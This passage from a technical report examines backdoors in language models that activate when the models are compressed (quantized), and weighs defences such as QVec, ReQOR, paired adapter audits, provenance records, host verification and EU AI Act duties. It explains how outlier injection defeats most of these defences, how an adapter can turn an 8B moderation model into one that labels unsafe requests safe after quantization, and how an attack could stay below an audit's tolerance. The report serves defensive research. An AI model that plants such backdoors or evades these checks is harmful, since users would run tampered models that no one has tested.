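Restoring all the directions raised the quantized models' average memory use from 2.81 GiB to 4.90 GiB. Seo and colleagues compare this with 9.74 GiB for the original models at 32 bits, but most people run unquantized models at 16 bits, which would take about 4.87 GiB. A user with that much memory could run the published unquantized model, which already behaves well.

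The version with 32 directions is therefore the practical one, at 2.90 GiB. Using fewer prompts also saves memory, because it reveals fewer directions. For Qwen2.5-3B, using 10 prompts instead of 50 shrank the full repair from about 2.6 GiB to 0.6 GiB, and the average success rate of Egashira and colleagues' attack stayed below 1%.

### Why outliers defeat most of these defences

Outlier injection doesn't depend on weights near the edges of their intervals. In the earlier example, where an outlier of 14 made the step size 2, a weight of −0.31 would have to move beyond −1 before it rounded to anything but zero. Noise of 0.001 is too small to do that, and QVec with α = 0.3 moves the weight only to −0.40. QuantGuard can round it only to 0 or −2, neither of which is close to −0.31.

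ReQOR avoids this problem because it stores its correction separately at higher precision, so it can add back −0.31 or any other value. When ReQOR restored only 32 directions, Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model tested, still complied with 22.0% of harmful requests in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4. Restoring all directions reduced both figures to below 1.5%.

These results conflict with a test in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, in which an attacker who knew about QVec added outliers to resist it. QVec still cut planted advertising in Gemma-2B from 89.7% to 0.3%. But that attacker used outliers only to widen the rounding steps, and kept the older design of keeping clean-up training inside the intervals. The attack was also clumsy, lowering one image classifier's normal accuracy from 90% to 61%.

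The outliers may also have widened the steps less than intended. According to the paper, a weight of 10 gives an 8-bit step of 10/7, or about 1.4, but 7 is the top level of a 4-bit grid. An 8-bit grid goes up to 127, which would make the step about 0.08. The test is therefore weak evidence that QVec can withstand an informed attacker, and outlier injection defeated QVec even though it was not designed to.

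Nobody has published a test of ReQOR against an attacker who knows how it works. Seo and colleagues say that such an attacker might keep the differences small on harmless prompts. An attacker could try this by planting behaviour that also needs a secret phrase, which 50 ordinary prompts would not contain. Seo and colleagues also tested only LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, so it's unclear how well the repair works on GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF models, where outlier injection matters most.

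### Removing a behaviour without detecting it

None of these defences shows whether anyone tampered with a model. This can be an advantage for a cautious user, who does not need to decide which models are suspicious. ReQOR with all directions raised the average MMLU score of four clean quantized models from 59.3 to 60.7, but noise of 0.001 lowered clean Gemma-2-2B's score from 56.0 to 53.6.

But a user who repairs a model without knowing it was malicious has no reason to report it, and other people will go on downloading it. ReQOR also leaves the planted behaviour in the quantized weights, so the behaviour would return if anyone removed the adapter or quantized the published model again without it. All these methods use the full-precision model as the example of good behaviour, so they can't remove anything harmful that it already does.

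Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, notes that traditional scanners have trouble finding a quantization-activated backdoor in the published model because the features behind it become dominant only after compression. Egashira and colleagues recommend that users test the quantized copy before relying on it, and that sharing sites test quantized copies of the models they host. Such tests work only if they include prompts that bring out the planted behaviour.

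Researchers have found internal signs of tampering, but these don't yet provide a usable detector. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, quantizing an attacked model made the planted behaviour more likely consistently across prompts, while clean models showed no such trend. But measuring this requires knowing what the attacker planted. Seo and colleagues found that the differences between full-precision and quantized outputs were 15% to 21% larger in three attacked models than in clean versions of the same models. This comparison requires a trusted clean version, and a user who had one could quantize it instead.

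## Compressed models and adapters from third parties

Most ways of repairing or testing a quantized model require the full-precision original, which many users never download. They run a file that a volunteer or company has quantized, or send their prompts to a host that runs the model. They may also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, from another publisher. Each of these parties can change how the model behaves, and the developer's safety tests may not cover those changes.

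### From the developer to the user

For example, a developer trains and tests a chat model with 8 billion weights, then publishes it on a model-sharing site, or hub, such as Hugging Face. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 16 GB, too much for many laptops. A volunteer quantizes them to Q4_K_M with llama.cpp and uploads the resulting file of about 5 GB. A user then runs this file in Ollama, perhaps without visiting the developer's page.

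In 2025, Egashira and colleagues reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models, which had been downloaded more than 100 million times through popular programs. Volunteers often make these models because k-quants take more computing than plain rounding, which users can apply as they load a model. In the attack described in *Mind the Gap*, the attacker publishes a full-precision model, a volunteer quantizes it in good faith, and the planted behaviour appears in the quantized file published under the volunteer's name.

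| Step | Who picks the method and calibration text | Who tests it | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's release | The developer, if the release is quantized | The developer | Whether the file matches the developer's upload |
| Quantized copy on a hub | The volunteer or company that makes it | The uploader, if anyone | How the file behaves, and whether the same settings reproduce it |
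| Local use | The user, for the key-value cache or any further quantization | The user | How the model answers their own prompts |
| Hosted service | The host | The host, and sometimes the developer | Only the replies |

Companies and governments can have the same problem internally. Dardini and colleagues describe a scenario in which a security team approves a translation model at full precision, someone then quantizes it for a field device with 6 to 8 GB of memory, and nobody tests it again. They don't claim that all military reviews work this way.

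A dishonest volunteer would have an easier job than the attackers in these experiments. The volunteer could fine-tune the model to misbehave, quantize it, and upload it as an ordinary quantized copy. The volunteer would not need a hidden trigger, because a user who never runs the full-precision model has nothing to compare the copy with.

Researchers built all the compression-triggered backdoors described so far for their own experiments, which show that such attacks are possible but not that anyone has used one outside research. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites an evaluation of public hubs that found malicious files among hundreds of thousands of models, but doesn't link any of those files to compression. Even if no real case came to light, that would be only mildly reassuring, because victims could easily mistake insecure code or a missing refusal for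 an ordinary fault of a small quantized model.

### What each safeguard proves

Some older model file formats allow code to run when someone opens the file, and file scanners typically look for such code. Planted behaviour is a pattern in billions of weights rather than code, so this kind of scan won't find it.

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since signing, so it would expose a file that someone swapped on the hub or during the download. It can't reveal behaviour that the original publisher planted, because the publisher would sign the attacked model just like a clean one.

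A provenance record lists the original model, software version and settings used to make a file. If the uploader writes the record, it is only a claim, although a signature makes it harder for the uploader to deny having made it. A record from an independent service that performed the quantization would be better evidence.

Anyone with the original model can check such a record by repeating the quantization and comparing the two files. The example block from the first section, with weights of 0.82, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.05, rounds to the integers 7, −3, 1 and 0. If the record lists plain rounding but the uploaded file contains 7, −3, 2 and 0, either the record or the file is wrong. If the record lists GPTQ, the 2 could be legitimate, because GPTQ may raise one weight to make up for an error in another. Repeating GPTQ also requires the calibration text, and even then, small differences in arithmetic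 between graphics processors might change a few weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

Repeating the quantization would expose a dishonest volunteer or altered software such as QuRA's, but not a backdoor in the original model. The attacker's version of the block, with −0.30, 0.17 and 0.05, rounds to −3, 1 and 0 every time, so an honest repeat reproduces the backdoor exactly. The check also saves an individual user no work, since someone who has quantized the original could use their own copy, but a hub could run the check once for everyone.

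Of these safeguards, only testing how the exact file behaves can reveal planted behaviour regardless of who put it there. A clean result still doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### An adapter that misbehaves once its base is quantized

A user who quantizes the developer's official release avoids any attack hidden in an altered copy, but *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* shows that a third party's adapter can still introduce one. In its experiments, neither the base model nor the quantization software has been tampered with. With the adapter installed, the model works normally at full precision, but once the user quantizes the base, it makes wrong decisions about a kind of input the attacker chose.

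Anyone can work out the rounding error that quantization introduces in a public model. With base weights W, quantized base weights Ŵ and adapter weights A, a layer computes Wx + Ax at full precision and Ŵx + Ax after quantization. For a given input x, the difference is (Ŵ − W)x, which doesn't depend on the adapter. An attacker can therefore measure this difference in advance and train an adapter whose decisions depend on whether the difference is present.

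The researchers attacked three adapters that make decisions for other software. The table shows how often each adapter made the attacker's chosen mistake on the targeted inputs. The 4-bit columns give the range across NF4, FP4, plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ.

| Task and base model | Mistake | Attacked adapter, full-precision base | Attacked adapter, 4-bit base | Clean adapter, 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
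| Content moderation, Llama-3.1-8B | Labels an unsafe request safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Financial sentiment, Mistral-7B | Labels negative text neutral | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
| Choosing a function, Qwen3-4B | Calls a different function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

The clean moderation adapter also made this mistake 7.3% of the time at full precision, so testing before quantization would have shown no difference between the two adapters. On other inputs, the attacked adapter was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

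The attack was weaker in formats that the attacker had not prepared for, but it still worked. With the base model in Q4_K_M, the financial adapter made the planted mistake on 44.0% of targeted inputs and the function adapter on 55.2%. Under LLM.int8(), the rates were only 12% to 16%. Attacks that alter the whole model can work well at 8 bits, so these rates may be low just because the adapters were prepared only for 4-bit errors, which are much larger than 8-bit errors.

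Some users merge an adapter into the base model and then quantize it. Doing this with AWQ cut the attack's success rate to 19.0% on moderation and 1.6% on function calls. With plain rounding, the function-calling adapter still called the wrong function 98.4% of the time, so merging and quantizing is not a dependable defence.

Simple measurements of the adapter's weights showed little sign of the attack. The overall size of the moderation adapter's weights was 14.82 before the attack and 14.85 after it. But the paper compares only three summary statistics. It cites PEFTGuard, a detector that looks for backdoors in an adapter's weights, but reports no test against it. At full precision, the attacked function adapter still chose the right function, but by a smaller margin than the clean one. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would miss this slight sign of the attack.

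### Testing the adapter in both states

The paper's remedy is a paired audit. The user runs the adapter on the same labelled questions twice, first with the full-precision base and then with the exact quantized base they plan to use. The questions are in groups, for example by correct answer, and for each group c the user computes

H_c = (answers that were right at full precision and wrong after quantization) / (questions in the group)

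The user rejects the adapter if H_c exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. Suppose a group has 60 unsafe requests. The adapter labels 56 of them correctly at full precision, but after quantization it labels 26 of those 56 as safe. H_c is then 26/60, or 0.43, far above the 0.125 tolerance that the researchers used for moderation.

Grouping matters because an overall average can hide a targeted attack. The financial task had nine groups of equal size, so an adapter could get one of them entirely wrong and lose only 11 points of overall accuracy.

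The researchers repeated the audit with 100 batches of questions for each combination of the three tasks and five 4-bit methods. The audit rejected the attacked adapter in all 100 batches for 14 of the 15 combinations and in 99 batches for the other. It rejected a clean adapter only under AWQ, in 4% of batches for the financial task and 1% for function calls.

These results look less impressive given the tolerances. The tolerance was 0.5 for the financial and function tasks, so an adapter could make new mistakes on half of a group and still pass. Clean adapters need some leeway, since AWQ alone lowered the clean financial adapter's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 95.6 to 78.7. But the audit covered only the five methods the attacker had prepared for, and at least 88% of attacks on those two tasks succeeded with those methods. With Q4_K_M, the financial attack succeeded 44% of the time,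 so it could easily stay below the tolerance and pass.

An attacker could also target a narrower topic. If only a tenth of the unsafe requests concern that topic, getting all of them wrong raises H_c by just 0.1, which might not be enough for a rejection. Splitting the requests into smaller groups would help, but the user doesn't know which topic to separate.

An adapter that is wrong both before and after quantization scores zero on this measure, so the audit also needs an ordinary accuracy test. A user with labelled questions could learn most of what matters by testing only the quantized combination. The comparison mainly shows that quantization caused the errors, which helps the user decide what to repair.

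The audit suits adapters that choose from a short list of answers. For a chat model, someone has to judge each reply, and in Kaya's tests even harmless 8-bit quantization changed some of the judge's labels. A paired audit of refusals would need a tolerance that allows for such changes.

A user can try to repair an adapter that fails. In the experiments, training it further on the quantized base with up to 256 trusted examples cut average attack success to 5.9% for moderation, 0.5% for financial text and zero for function calls. Halving the adapter's effect required no training and worked well for moderation and function calls, but 29.7% of attacks on financial text still succeeded, and F1 there fell by 21.8 points. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's entries hardly helped. ReQOR might also work, since it restores part of the rounding error that the adapter reacts to, but this would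 need testing.

### Models that developers quantize themselves

If a developer quantizes a model before the final safety tests, the tests apply to the weights that people download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes two open models with more than 90% of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that takes 4.25 bits per weight including scales. OpenAI quantized these weights before post-training, the stage that usually includes safety training.

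OpenAI also ran all its evaluations in MXFP4. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists safety scores for eight kinds of forbidden request, where 1 is a perfect score. The larger model scored between 0.967 and 1, and the smaller one between 0.947 and 1. Without scores for a full-precision version, we can't tell how much quantization reduced refusals. But for someone who runs the released file, the final score matters more than the change from full precision.

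In Kaya's tests, MXFP4 damaged ordinary predictions more than any other format. But Kaya rounded the models after training had finished, while OpenAI's models could adapt to the format during post-training.

NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as natively quantized to INT4, with "lossless" reductions in memory use and response time. This does not show that safety was preserved, because several models in Kadadekar's audit kept their quality but refused less often.

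Releasing only quantized weights also prevents most of these attacks, because they depend on a difference between the unquantized and quantized versions. A dishonest developer could still plant behaviour that responds to another trigger, such as a secret phrase or a further round of compression.

The benefit lasts only until someone changes the weights. NVIDIA recommends fine-tuning gpt-oss by converting it to a 16-bit format, training it in that format, and then using quantization-aware training to return it to 4 bits. Without the last step, plain rounding could erase small changes, as it did with DeepSeek-V3's new style. OpenAI's safety scores no longer apply to the fine-tuned model, and whoever fine-tuned it might test the 16-bit version instead of the 4-bit one.

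### Checking a model on someone else's server

A user of a hosted model can't inspect the file. The host may quantize the weights or the key-value cache, or change the chat template, without telling anyone. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that performance is inconsistent among the companies that host the K2 models, and that users have no easy way to check it.

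Moonshot responded with a test that sends the same prompts to its own service and to each host. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the test compares when the model calls a tool, such as a search function, and what it puts in the call. In the November 2025 results on Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* page, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on the host Fireworks, and every call had the correct format.

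Moonshot measures agreement with an F1 score, which drops when a host makes tool calls that the official service doesn't, or misses calls that it does make. The minimum score for K2 Thinking is 73%. Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than the official service, so it could have scored as high as 2 × 1,703 / (1,958 + 1,703), or 93%. The minimum is probably low because the test uses a temperature of 1, at which even the same host's output varies from run to run. A test of refusals would need a stricter minimum, because a host that lost a tenth of the official model's refusals could still score about 95%.

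Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other hosts. The six checks cover sampling settings, reading text in images, visual questions, competition maths, tool calls and coding, but none measures refusals. The maths problems require long answers, which can expose cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

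A gap between hosts can come from sampling settings or chat templates instead of quantization. Moonshot traced many of the early complaints to sampling settings, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run K2 to use versions with updated chat templates. Kadadekar also suspected that chat templates caused a large difference in refusals.

Moonshot could test safety in the same way, by replaying harmful requests along with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Some prompts would have to stay secret, or a host could recognize them and treat them differently. Moonshot would also have to repeat the test, because a host can change its set-up at any time. The test would show whether a host had weakened the model's refusals, but it would not reveal behaviour that the developer had planted, because the official service would probably behave the same way.

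### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list quantization among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. If the developer quantizes a model or has someone else do it, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

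This matters most for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which should include their own quantized releases. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the main documentation duties, so users of a small open model may get little information about how it was tested.

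By contrast, an independent volunteer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

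Ordinary quantization uses far less computing than that limit. When a volunteer can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train a model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². GPTQ needed four hours to quantize OPT-175B. At 300 trillion operations per second, a speed the Commission uses in one of its examples, that is about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a seven-thousandth of the limit. It's also doubtful whether rounding weights counts as training.

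The amount of computing used for a modification is a poor measure of its effect on safety. Egashira and colleagues needed only about three hours to prepare a 3-billion-weight model for their code attack, work that would also fall far below the limit. However, the limit is only indicative. The Commission judges each case individually and could treat a small modification as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk.

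*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the compute used to train a model also counts toward its quantized version, so quantizing a model doesn't take it outside the rules. This reading is reasonable because the quantized weights come directly from the original ones. The article applies the same reasoning to distillation, but the Commission's annex doesn't count the parent model's training compute toward a distilled model.

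A quantized copy can therefore still be a general-purpose model under the Act, but the volunteer who made it usually isn't its provider. The hub isn't the provider either, because a developer who uploads a model to someone else's site remains its provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

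In December 2025, Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposed combining the computing limit with a review of whether a modification creates or increases risk. Anyone who made a substantial change would become both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and could be liable for defects. The paper's table of ways to modify a model runs from changing the prompt to distillation but omits quantization. Under the proposed test, quantizing a model to 4 bits might count as a substantial change if the copy lost most of its refusals, even though quantizing takes very little computing.

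Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping the base model so that investigators can trace a fault. They argue that if the base model behaves well in standard tests, it is reasonable to blame whoever customized it. But if the original publisher had planted a backdoor that compression triggers, the full-precision model would pass and the quantized copy would fail, so investigators could wrongly blame the volunteer who quantized it. If the volunteer had published the quantization settings, investigators could repeat the process with trusted software. If they got the same file, they would know that the volunteer had added nothing.
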